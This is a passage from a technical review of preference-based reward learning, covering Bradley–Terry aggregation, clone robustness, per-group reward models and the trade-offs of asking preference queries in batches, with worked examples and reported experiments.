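Many systems fit a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's pooled answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this model ranks the options by their Borda counts if people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each option any score. An option's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins against the other options, added up over all the people.

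Suppose five people prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A. Now add a near-copy of C that nobody can tell apart from C, so that comparisons between the two split evenly:

| Option | Borda count without the copy | Borda count with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 |
| B | 9 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 5.5 |
| Copy of C | – | 5.5 |

The copy gives A five more wins and B seven more, which puts B first. Nobody has changed their mind, and five of the seven people still prefer A to every other option. The Kemeny rule would keep A first.

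Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard way of fitting rewards has this weakness. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an option very similar to an existing one barely changes the learned rewards. Their remedy gives less weight to options that closely resemble others. In the example, if C and its copy each count as half an option, the scores of A and B return to 10 and 9.

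They also tested both methods on language-model answers to a single prompt, with other language models as judges. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's rewards much more than the weighted method's. The same problem could affect a robot that generates its own queries. If it produces many clips of nearly the same behaviour, people's opinions of that behaviour will have extra influence.

Even perfectly balanced data isn't enough to determine the group's average reward. Suppose one person's reward for A is 10 higher than for B, and another's is 1 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 63% of their pooled comparisons. If the first person's difference were 20, A would still win about 63%, but its average lead over B would rise from 4.5 to 9.5. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward for every population, even with unlimited comparisons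 and only two people.

### When training overrules a unanimous preference

A fitted reward can also contradict a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show why with an example that needs only one person. In terms of the delivery robot, suppose this person gives clearance a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 0.1, and compares three routes:

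| Route | Speed | Clearance | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The person prefers A to C and C to B. A differs from B and C almost entirely in speed, and that difference is a hundred times as large as any difference between B and C. If the weight vector must have length 1, the Bradley–Terry fit puts nearly all of the weight on speed and ranks B above C. This contradicts the person's answer about B and C, but it slightly raises the probability the fit assigns to the two answers involving A. A vote count would score the person's own weights higher, because they agree with all three answers.

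With several people, the weight vector needs no explicit limit on its length because disagreement has a similar effect. A longer vector increases the penalty for every answer that goes against it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains with more flexible reward functions, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights.

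Changing the questions works better. For linear rewards, the fit provably respects every unanimous preference if the difference vectors point evenly in all directions and have equal length, under some further assumptions. It can still go against a majority preference. The result is for an idealised dataset, but it gives another reason to choose varied queries and to avoid letting a few large differences dominate a batch.

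Nasipuri and colleagues change the training rather than the comparisons. Their method penalises a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it contradicts. On a dataset that records who gave each answer, the learned reward contradicted 16% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

### Learning a few rewards instead of one

When people's preferences differ, the designer can learn several reward functions and match each person to one. A separate reward for everyone would need many answers per person, and engineers would have to check every resulting policy before release. Kim and colleagues compromise by learning one reward for each group of people, and the designer chooses the number of groups. People in their study label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, but the grouping could work with comparisons too.

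Their program first trains a shared network on everyone's recorded clips to predict how the robot's state will change. This step doesn't use the labels, so false labels can't affect it. The program then alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the reward function that best predicts that person's labels.
2. It retrains each reward function mainly on its own group's labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a small group doesn't overfit.

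If every label had the same error rate, the first step would assign each person to the reward function with the most votes across their labels.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. Each of 30 simulated users cared about three features to different degrees and labelled 50 clips. The researchers used a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups, to measure how well the groups matched the users' real tastes. With two groups, the method scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27. The alternatives estimated each user's tastes separately before grouping them, which is difficult with only 50 labels.

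They then trained a policy for each group and measured how well it suited the users, using the average, the average for the worst-off 30%, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality. With accurate labels, three or five rewards did better on all three measures than a single shared reward or methods that model each user separately. The advantage largely remained when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels. Modelling each user separately might do as well if each person gave many more labels. The researchers have not yet tested the method with real people.

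The right number of groups depends on how people's tastes differ. For the three people in the majority cycle, three reward functions would fit all nine answers. With only two, the program would have to fit one function to two people who disagree on two of the three comparisons.

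## Why larger batches need more questions

A learner that chooses a whole batch of questions in advance may waste some of them. It wastes the most when it is trying to find a single unknown number, and it can waste none when it is trying to find many unrelated ones.

### One unknown temperature

Suppose the learner has to find a person's ideal room temperature. As in the earlier example, each comparison shows which side of a midpoint the ideal is on. If every answer is true and the learner asks one question at a time, it can choose each midpoint to halve the remaining interval. N questions then shrink the interval by a factor of 2^N.

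In a batch, the learner has to place all N midpoints in advance. The best it can do is space them evenly, which cuts the interval into N + 1 equal parts, and the answers show which part contains the ideal. Ten questions in sequence shrink the interval 1,024-fold, while a batch of ten shrinks it 11-fold. The answers in a batch are partly redundant, because a person whose ideal is below 18 °C will also place it below 20 °C and 22 °C. N answers can therefore form only N + 1 patterns instead of 2^N.

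The table compares four ways to narrow the interval 1,024-fold, assuming that each answer takes 5 seconds and each round adds 60 seconds for the learner to update its candidates and choose new questions.

| Batch size | Rounds | Questions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 650 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 375 seconds |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 430 seconds |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 5,175 seconds |

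Asking questions one at a time takes too many rounds, while one huge batch requires too many answers. Among equal-sized batches, batches of ten questions are the fastest, finishing in three rounds and 330 seconds.

The best batch size depends on how the fixed time per round compares with the time per answer. With 60 seconds per round and 5 seconds per answer, the interval shrinks fastest per second with batches of about eight. Ten does better in the example because it finishes in three rounds instead of four. If the fixed time were ten minutes per round, the best size would be about 42.

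Yang and Carbonell, in *Buy-in-Bulk Active Learning*, model the cost of a batch of x questions as a·xᵖ + b, where b is the set-up cost and p is below 1 if people get faster with practice. They point out that delay can matter more than the number of questions. A seriously ill patient may get worse while doctors run one test after another, so running more tests at once can be better. Large batches also make more sense when several people can answer in parallel. If 1,023 people each answered one question about a preference they all shared, the single batch would take 65 seconds, although the total work would be the same.

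With r rounds, the number of questions in the table is r · (1,024^(1/r) − 1). Yang and Carbonell prove a similar formula for general candidate sets, assuming error-free answers, equal batches and a unanimous vote. To reach an error rate of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs at most on the order of

r · (1/ε)^(1/r) · ζ^(1 − 1/r) · (d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers, where d is the VC dimension and ζ the disagreement coefficient. At ε = 1/1,024, the factor (1/ε)^(1/r) is 1,024 for one round, 32 for two and 4 for five. The first few rounds therefore bring most of the saving, and a learner that can afford only two rounds is already much better off than one that asks everything at once.

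### Many features at once

The loss shrinks when there are several things to learn. Suppose the person has an ideal value for each of ten room settings, such as temperature, brightness and humidity, and each setting adds to the reward separately. Two rooms that differ only in temperature then test only the ideal temperature. A batch with one question about each setting halves all ten intervals at once. To narrow every interval 1,024-fold at the same speeds as before, the learner needs:

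| Batch size | Rounds | Questions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6,500 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,100 seconds |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 1,050 seconds |
| 310 | 2 | 620 | 3,220 seconds |

Batches of ten need no extra questions because each question concerns a different setting, and an answer about brightness wouldn't have helped the learner choose a question about temperature. Larger batches contain several questions about the same setting. The learner must choose them all before getting any answers, so some are wasted and it needs more questions in total.

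Rolet and Teytaud (2010), in *Complexity Bounds for Batch Active Learning in Classification*, use a similar construction to prove that, for some problems, the number of rounds falls in proportion to the batch size until the batch size reaches the VC dimension, d, and then only in proportion to the logarithm of the batch size. They prove the limit by counting the possible patterns of answers. When d is at least 3, a batch of N questions can produce at most about N^d patterns, so doubling a large batch adds at most about d bits of information.

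The same count applies to linear rewards. With two features, each question's boundary is a line through the origin. Ten such lines cut the circle of reward directions into at most 20 arcs, so ten answers can form at most 20 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. With six features they can form up to 764, and with ten features all 1,024. A batch of ten questions can therefore be very wasteful for a reward with two features and much less so for one with ten.

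Rolet and Teytaud also show how to turn any one-at-a-time strategy into batches. In a single round, the learner asks the first question, both possible second questions, and all four possible third questions. It then follows the path that the one-at-a-time strategy would have taken and can ignore the other four answers. These seven questions replace three rounds, and in general 2^D − 1 questions replace D rounds. The single temperature is the worst case for batching, since seven evenly spaced midpoints shrink its interval by the same amount as three questions in sequence.

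Robots usually fall between these extremes. A designer can describe two rooms that differ only in temperature, but a robot that drives faster may also pass closer to people. The learner then can't always test one feature without changing another.

### Three kinds of responsiveness

Designers who call small batches more responsive may mean that the machine can choose the next question in light of the last answer, change its behaviour soon after feedback, or keep up with a person whose preferences change. The examples above concern only the choice of questions.

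A learner can change its behaviour promptly even if it chooses questions in large batches. Zhou and Biyik's method updates its posterior after every answer, and could do so mid-batch. A voting rule has to wait longer, though not always until the last answer. If a candidate needs eight votes out of ten, the learner can remove it at its third disagreement, because it can no longer reach eight. A learner might also base every question on the latest answer but retrain the robot's control program only overnight, so the user would see no effect until the next day.

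Small batches alone don't let a learner follow changing preferences. Suppose the learner has narrowed the ideal temperature to between 20.5 °C and 21.5 °C, and in summer the person starts to prefer 18 °C. If the learner can only remove candidates, it can't bring 18 °C back, whatever its batch size. It could do so by discarding old answers, as Jaulin's localisation method does with old sensor readings, and smaller batches would let it discard them in smaller steps.

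A large batch is also more likely to mix old preferences with new ones. If preferences change halfway through a batch of ten queries, and the old and new rewards disagree on every query, each reward gets five votes and a threshold of eight votes removes both.

A system may itself change the preferences it is trying to learn. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems, whose suggestions influence what users prefer and so alter the data the system later learns from. The paper reviews methods that update their behaviour only a few times, as a compromise between learning from a fixed dataset and updating continually. With fewer updates, each version stays in use for longer and has more time to influence people before the learner corrects it.

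### Diminishing returns from questions

Much of the theory of choosing questions in sequence rests on diminishing returns. A measure of benefit is submodular if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend this idea to questions whose answers arrive along the way. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected benefit of asking question q after seeing the answers ψ. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

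Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ, with or without others. In other words, further answers never raise a question's expected benefit.

Removing candidates has this property when answers are error-free. In the delivery robot example, twelve directions are equally likely at the start, and a query's benefit is the share of those twelve that it removes. If the query at 105° is asked first, it removes six directions, or half. If it is asked after the query at 15° has been answered, only six directions are left and it removes three, or a quarter.

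Golovin and Krause prove that a greedy learner, which always asks the question with the highest expected benefit, then achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best strategy achieves with the same number of questions. The guarantee also requires that no question has a negative expected benefit, which holds here because a question can't restore a removed candidate.

Bounding the number of questions a greedy learner needs to finish took longer. Golovin and Krause first claimed that this number exceeds the best strategy's average by at most a logarithmic factor, but the proof had a flaw, and their corrected version squared the logarithm. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019) proved the original claim in a slightly different form in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*. Suppose the robot has 200 queries to choose from and the best strategy needs four answers on average to find one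 of the twelve directions. The greedy learner's limit is about 300 answers under the squared bound and about 40 under the newer one. With queries available at every angle, greedy questioning needs at most four answers, so both bounds are very loose.

### Greedy batches

A greedy learner can also build a batch one question at a time. It starts with the question that has the highest expected benefit, then repeatedly adds the one that would add most to those already chosen, averaged over the answers they might get, until the batch is full. Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, prove that a greedy strategy is competitive with the best batch strategy. According to the survey *Active Learning* (2020), Fujii and Kashima later derived guarantees for small batches and for questions that arrive in a stream.

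A batch strategy can be competitive with other batch strategies and still need more questions than asking one at a time. In the temperature example, a greedy batch of three puts one midpoint at the center of the range and the other two at the quarter points, which is the best possible batch of three. The learner still needs 15 questions, compared with 10 when it asks them one at a time.

Chen and Krause also found, to their surprise, that batches sometimes need only a few more questions than asking one at a time. The room with ten settings shows how this can happen. It doesn't hold in general, because Esfandiari and colleagues prove that fixed batches of size b can reduce what a learner achieves by a factor of roughly b/log² b in the worst case. Ignoring the unknown constant and using base-2 logarithms, that factor is about 2 for batches of 100 and 10 for batches of 1,000. It is about 1 for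 batches of ten, so this result gives no reason to avoid them.

### How few rounds are enough

Esfandiari and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid most of the loss without asking one question at a time. If there are n possible questions and the learner may ask K of them, their method needs on the order of log n · log K rounds to come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing 63% of what the best strategy achieves by asking all K questions in sequence. They also prove that no method can guarantee any fixed share of what that strategy achieves if the number of rounds grows more slowly than log n.

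Batching saves many rounds only when there are many questions. With a million possible queries and 10,000 answers, log₂ n · log₂ K is about 265, far below the 10,000 rounds needed to ask one question at a time. With 60 answers, as many as Biyik and colleagues collected in most of their tests, it is about 118, more than the 60 rounds needed without batching. The formula leaves out a constant, so the comparison is rough, but the result seems more relevant to large labelling projects than to one person teaching a robot.

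This result also assumes the learner has the right probabilities for the possible answers. The classification method in *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* also needs only logarithmically many rounds.

### More answers in each round

One result seems to favour large batches. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse COPO, one of the methods that Singhal and colleagues compared with AERO. They measure regret, the sum over all rounds of how far the current model's expected score falls below the best achievable score. For linear rewards and one answer per round, they prove that regret after T rounds is at most about C · √T, ignoring logarithmic terms, where C doesn't depend on T. They add that collecting k answers per round shrinks the bound by a factor of √k.

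This compares k answers per round with one answer per round over the same number of rounds, so the larger batches also supply k times as many answers. For a fair comparison, let n = kT be the total number of answers. The average regret per round is then at most

C · √T / (√k · T) = C / √(kT) = C / √n

For a fixed number of answers, the bound on average regret per round does not depend on the batch size. With 1,000 answers, it is about 0.032 · C whether the learner collects them in 1,000 rounds of one or in 100 rounds of ten. The bound on total regret is ten times lower with batches of ten, but only because there are a tenth as many rounds. For the same number of answers, the only gain from larger batches is less waiting.

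The extension to k answers is also less certain than the original bound, because Bai and colleagues prove only the case of one answer per round and say that the extension follows readily. It can't hold for arbitrarily large k, since a larger batch isn't always more varied. If all the responses in a batch differ in only one of ten features, even a million answers give no information about the other nine, and the learner needs another round.

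Still, batching should add proportionally fewer questions when answers are noisy. Suppose 20% of the answers about room temperature are false, independently. If the learner asks each question 15 times and takes the majority, ten steps of binary search all go the right way about 96% of the time. The learner can put the 15 repetitions in one batch because the question doesn't depend on the answers to earlier repetitions. If it asked one at a time, it could stop as soon as one side had eight votes, after about ten answers on average. Over the ten steps, batching raises the total from about 100 answers to 150 but cuts the time from about 6,500 seconds to 1,350.

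### Batches that start small and grow

The batch size can grow from round to round. In a doubling schedule, the batches contain 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 questions, which makes 1,023 questions in ten rounds. Each batch is only one question larger than all the earlier ones combined, so even for the last question in a batch, the learner has half as many answers as it would have if it asked one question at a time. If its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, having half the answers makes the error about 1.4 times as large.

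Ten equal batches of about 102 questions would take the same total time as the doubling schedule, but the user would wait about 570 seconds for the first change in behaviour instead of 65.

Growing batches don't help in every problem. In the error-free temperature search, questions divide the interval as cleanly at the end as at the start, so equal batches need the fewest questions for a given number of rounds. Two batches of 31 questions, 62 in total, narrow the interval 1,024-fold. A batch of 15 followed by one of 63 narrows it by the same amount but takes 78 questions.

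Noise changes this if people make more mistakes on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it, so a learner that needs 10 answers for its first stage might need 40, 160 and 640 for the next three. Most of the questions come in the last stage, where the learner must collect many answers before it can choose better questions.

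The voting rule also matters because a small first batch can permanently remove the true reward, even if later batches are larger and their votes more reliable. A designer who wants to start with small batches could use probabilistic weights or a pooled count at first, and apply separate cuts only once the batches are large.

Yang and Carbonell give another reason to grow batches, which is that the learner may not know in advance how many questions it needs. Their cost-adaptive method, for error-free answers, works as follows:

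1. The learner sends a small batch and removes every candidate that disagrees with an answer.
2. If the share of queries on which the remaining candidates disagree has not yet halved, it sends a larger batch. It chooses the size so that the new batch costs at least twice as much as a single batch containing all the questions since the last restart would have cost.
3. Once that share has halved, it starts again with a small batch.

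With 60 seconds per round and 5 seconds per answer, the batches contain 14, 42 and 126 questions. If the learner needs all three, they take 1,090 seconds in total, including 690 for the third. Because the time per batch grows so quickly, the earlier batches add only moderately to the time the last one takes. If 14 questions are enough, the learner avoids asking 126. Starting with a small batch again after each halving saves time whenever the next halving is easier than the last.

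If batches only ever grow, the learner becomes slow to detect a change in preferences. In the doubling schedule, the last batch takes about 43 minutes to answer, and someone who changes their mind near the start of it could spend most of that time on questions chosen for their old preferences. If such changes are expected, the learner can cap the batch size, or return to small batches when recent answers no longer fit the candidates it has kept.

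## What experiments with batch size show

The earliest experiments on batched preference queries were mainly about computing time. A learner that searches for the best next question can take a minute or more to find it while the person waits.

### How long a question takes to generate

Bıyık and Sadigh compared the time a program took to generate questions one at a time and in batches of ten. Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with mutual information as the score. The table gives the computing time per question in seconds. For batches, this is the time for the whole batch divided by ten, shown as a range across selection methods.

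| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batches of ten, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batches of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 | 36.4 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Tossing an object | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 | 46.2 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 | 69.4 | 3.0–3.4 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 | 146.3 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 | – | – |
| Robot arm | – | – | too slow to measure | 3.3–3.7 |

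The batch figures of about 3 seconds per question are averages. The person waits about 30 seconds for a batch and then answers ten questions without a pause. For 60 questions in the 2024 driving task, the total wait is about 3 minutes with batches and 36 minutes without them. For the swimming robot, it is about 3 minutes with batches and nearly two and a half hours without them. Biyik and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study by Palan and colleagues, which generated questions one at a time, raised concerns about the speed.

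These timings depend heavily on the set-up, so the general pattern matters more than the exact ratios. Between the two papers, the timing for one-at-a-time queries fell by more than half for driving and by more than two thirds for tossing.

### Two different searches

The comparison is also uneven because the two methods searched different sets of questions. The one-at-a-time program built each question from scratch, adjusting the starting state and every action in both behaviours until the score stopped improving. In Lunar Lander, which has two controls and five time steps, the program had to adjust 20 numbers for the two behaviours, plus the starting state. The robot arm has seven controls and 19 time steps, which makes 266 numbers, and the program couldn't produce questions for it in a reasonable time.

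The batch program never built a question and only chose from its pool of prepared pairs.

Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the timings. They argue that asking questions one at a time would be slow even with a prepared pool, because the learner would have to sample new reward weights and rescore the pool after every answer instead of after every tenth. They didn't time that version, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Greedy selection does almost nothing after scoring the pool, and every other batch method took less than half a second longer per question than the fastest. Sampling and scoring must therefore take most of the 30 seconds per batch.

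A one-at-a-time learner with the same pool would then need nearly 30 seconds per question. That is close to the 36 seconds measured for driving but only a fifth of the 146 seconds for the swimming robot. On this estimate, batching itself speeds up question generation about tenfold, and any further advantage comes from the easier search.

The different searches also affect how much the learner gains from each question. On Lunar Lander and the tossing task, the one-at-a-time learner learned little per question, although it saw every answer before choosing the next question. Biyik and colleagues attribute this to its search failing to find good questions. They expect that a learner choosing one question at a time from the prepared pool would learn more per question than their batch learners do.

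Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 paper includes a test where the search is less of an obstacle. They used an artificial system whose features are its control inputs, so the program can produce any combination of features directly. The simulated user made mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model. Over ten runs, the program learned the most from a given number of questions when it chose them one at a time, less with the batch methods, and least with random questions.

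Batch querying performs best when learning is measured against computing time. In the 2024 paper, Biyik and colleagues plotted the first four minutes of learning, averaged over 100 runs, and the determinantal method clearly beat both one-at-a-time and random questioning. In four minutes, the one-at-a-time program can generate six driving questions or one question about the swimming robot, while the batch program can generate about 80 for either task. The simulated users answered instantly. Real answering time would narrow the gap, because it would add the same number of seconds to each question under both methods.

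### Changing the batch size

Both papers also varied the batch size and report the expected trade-off between computing time per question and the number of questions needed. Bıyık and Sadigh used successive elimination on the artificial system, with ten runs per size. Biyik and colleagues used the determinantal method on the driving task, with 100 runs per size and a new random true reward each time.

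In the driving test, the shortlist held 20 candidate queries for each place in the batch, so a larger batch drew on queries further down the ranking. Some of the extra questions it needed may have been due to these weaker candidates, as well as to the lack of recent answers.

The measured times suggest how large a batch is worth using. Suppose each round of the driving task needs 29 seconds of computing, whatever the batch size, and the person takes 5 seconds per answer:

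| Batch size | Computing per question | Total time per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 5 | 5.8 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| 10 | 2.9 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| 20 | 1.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds |

Asking questions in batches of ten takes less total time than asking them one at a time, unless batching requires more than 4.3 times as many questions. Increasing the batch size from 10 to 100 cuts the time per question by only a third, so it reduces the total time only if the number of questions grows by less than about half.

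Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, but neither tests it.

### Ten people and 150 questions per task

Bıyık and Sadigh also tried batches with people. Ten users, none of whom had seen the tasks before, answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing an object towards two baskets. The program used successive elimination with the older volume-removal score. The later paper gives a batch size of ten, or 15 batches per task. The researchers asked for safe and efficient driving but let each user decide which basket to aim for.

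Eight of the ten users had very similar driving preferences. Of the other two, one preferred hitting another car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The learner's weight estimates were less certain for these two users.

Preferences varied more in the tossing task. Three users wanted the nearer basket. Some who wanted the distant one preferred a long throw that missed to a throw that landed in the nearer basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt. Others weren't sure how to judge throws that landed between the baskets, and the learner's estimates of their preferences remained less certain.

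The researchers judged that the simulated car drove sensibly after 70 questions, or seven batches, and that the tossing was reasonable after 100. They judged by the resulting behaviour because nobody knows a real person's true weights. In the driving test, they fixed the car's speed and let the program choose only the steering.

The study shows that batches of ten can work with people who sometimes answer inconsistently. It can't show how many extra questions batching requires, because every user had the same batch size and nobody answered random or one-at-a-time questions. A one-at-a-time group would have been impractical because, at the 2018 speeds, generating 150 driving questions would have taken over three hours, compared with about 14 minutes in batches.

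### Batches of 5 to 20 with false answers

Xie and colleagues tested batch cutting with batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the simulated walking robot, with 20% false answers and five runs per size. Performance was similar at all four sizes, and they concluded that learning isn't sensitive to batch size.

That conclusion is reasonable for the range they tested, but the range is narrow. Their main test at this error rate used 1,200 answers, which allows 240 rounds with batches of 5 and 60 rounds with batches of 20. Even the largest batches leave the learner many chances to use earlier answers when it chooses new questions. In theory, most of the benefit of extra rounds comes from the first few, so these batch sizes should give similar results. Three batches of 400 would be a harder test.

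In the main test with batches of ten, the robot scored 447 on average, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs. If scores for other batch sizes vary as much, five runs of each can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 20 points. The oracle scored 473, so there is little room for improvement at the end of training, and batch size could matter more early on.

The placement of the errors matters more for applying the result to people. As in the main tests, every batch probably contained exactly the intended share of false answers, so no batch was ever unlucky. The next table assumes instead that each of 1,200 answers has an independent 20% chance of being false, and gives the average number of batches with more false answers than the tolerant rule allows:

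| Batch size | Batches | Over the limit at γ = 0.2 | Over the limit at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 63 | 14 |
| 10 | 120 | 39 | 15 |
| 15 | 80 | 28 | 5 |
| 20 | 60 | 22 | 5 |

Batches of 15 or 20 would therefore produce fewer votes that remove the true reward. The experiment can't reveal this advantage if every batch contained the same share of errors. (At γ = 0.3, batches of 5 and 15 also benefit from rounding, which lets them tolerate more than 30% false answers.)

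Nor does the test include batches of one, the usual point of comparison, with which the tolerant rule removes nothing at γ = 0.2.

### Waiting until there is enough to ask

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared three learners on the simulated cart and pole, one that collects answers in every round and two that wait before collecting them. They didn't test a series of batch sizes. In each round, the learner draws a plausible reward function at random, trains a policy on it, and produces five new pairs of behaviours.

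The first version asks about all five pairs immediately and then updates its estimate of the reward, so even the version without waiting uses batches of five. The second version saves its pairs until asking about all of them together would double the determinant, and then does so. The third also waits, but selects which questions to ask. Each run lasted 30 rounds and could use at most 150 answers, which a program generated from the task's built-in reward.

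In ten runs of each version, all three reached rewards competitive with those of a policy trained directly on the true reward. Training that policy took 4,915,200 queries to the true reward. Waiting for answers did no obvious harm on this simple task. The third version asks fewer questions because it selects which pairs to ask about, not because it waits, since the second version also waits but asks about every pair.

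While it waited for new answers, the learner also drew a different reward function in each round and trained a new policy on it, so the pairs in a batch came from varied behaviour. A robot that repeated one policy until its batch was full might learn less.

The first version compares each new policy with the one from the previous round, while the waiting versions compare it with a policy trained on their latest reward estimate. A difference in results could therefore come from the choice of comparison policy as well as from the delay.

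Waiting for the determinant to double makes batches grow on their own. Early questions cover new directions and raise the determinant quickly, while later ones add proportionally less. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a limit on the number of updates:

updates ≤ d / ln(1 + C) · ln(1 + T·B² / (λd))

Here d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, and B is a limit on the size of the features summed over a behaviour. The learner starts from λ times the identity matrix. C sets how much the determinant must grow, and C = 1 means it must double. With four features and B and λ both equal to 1, the limit is 21 updates in 150 rounds, 34 in 1,500 and 47 in 15,000, so it slightly more than doubles when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

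In theory, too, waiting has a modest effect, multiplying the main term of the regret bound by about √(1 + C), or 1.41 when the determinant must double.

The researchers also tested versions that choose behaviour only to learn about the reward. All three again ended with competitive policies, and the version that selected its questions again needed the fewest. They performed poorly during training, as expected, which would matter if a person had to live with the robot while it learned.

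### Feedback for personalised language models

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear advantage for larger batches, but in a different kind of learning. Their system, AlignXada, learns written instructions and doesn't change any model's weights. It uses the instructions to shorten a written summary of a user's preferences for a particular task, such as writing an email or predicting a product rating.

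Each update works as follows:

1. A language model uses the current instructions to rewrite the preference summaries for a batch of examples.
2. A second model uses each rewritten summary to answer that example's prompt.
3. A program scores the answers against reference answers and summarises the errors.
4. A third model revises the instructions in light of this summary.

The batch size is the number of examples behind each revision. Liu and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 on 13 tasks, with the same pool of examples and the same number of updates. The table compares the results with those from the full, unshortened summary:

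| Examples per update | Tasks improved | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 13 | −0.33 points | −0.91 points |
| 10 | 7 of 13 | – | – |
| 20 | 11 of 13 | +2.58 points | +1.94 points |

A program scored the answers on benchmark data, without human judges. It counted exact matches on multiple-choice questions, measured the distance from the reference rating, and checked how much of the wording matched in written reviews. The "feedback" is therefore automatic, and the examples aren't preference queries.

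Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage. With five examples, one unusual failure can strongly influence the new instructions, while twenty examples make it easier to distinguish a recurring problem from an isolated one. The shortened summaries were about the same length at every batch size, between 20.5% and 21.7% of the original, so the larger batches didn't do better by keeping more text.

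However, the larger batches also supplied more feedback. Over five updates, batches of 5 provide 25 scored examples and batches of 20 provide 100, counting any repeats. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a larger batch from that of more data. A fairer test would compare five updates of 20 examples with twenty updates of 5.

A separate test suggests that extra updates alone may not help much. Liu and colleagues ran the system with limits of five and ten updates and kept the instructions that scored best on a development set. The chosen instructions appeared within the first five updates for 12 of the 13 tasks, and within the first two for eight.

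The results of this test are also noisy. Ten updates did better than five on seven tasks, but on six of those the winning instructions came from the first five updates. The later updates can't explain those six improvements, so the runs must have differed by chance. The rise from 4 improved tasks to 11 is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences between batch sizes may not be. The researchers didn't try batches above 20 because the examples would not fit in the model's context budget.

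Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026) compares much more extreme schedules. A method that updated its models incrementally used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Offline training is like a single huge batch, since the learner can't use any answer to decide what to ask next. The tenfold reduction in labels is consistent with the theoretical penalty for delayed updates, but frequent updates may explain only part of it, because the method also differs from offline training in other ways.

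### Choosing together and showing together

A learner can choose ten questions together and still show them one at a time. Showing them all on one page could change the answers. A person might notice an inconsistency in their answers and correct it, or might judge a clip against others on the page instead of the one it is paired with.

The batch-size tests by Bıyık and Sadigh, Biyik and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues can't show whether the number of questions on a page affects people's answers, because the users were simulated and answer the same way however the questions are presented. The study with ten people used only one batch size. A direct test would ask the same questions, vary only how many appear on a page, and repeat some later to see how often people contradict themselves.

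The result would matter especially for voting, because if people make more mistakes near the end of a long page, those mistakes fall in the same batch and are more likely to exceed its limit. A program could reduce this risk by mixing questions from several batches on each page and sorting the answers back into their batches before counting the votes. However, the learner would have to choose those batches before seeing any of the answers.
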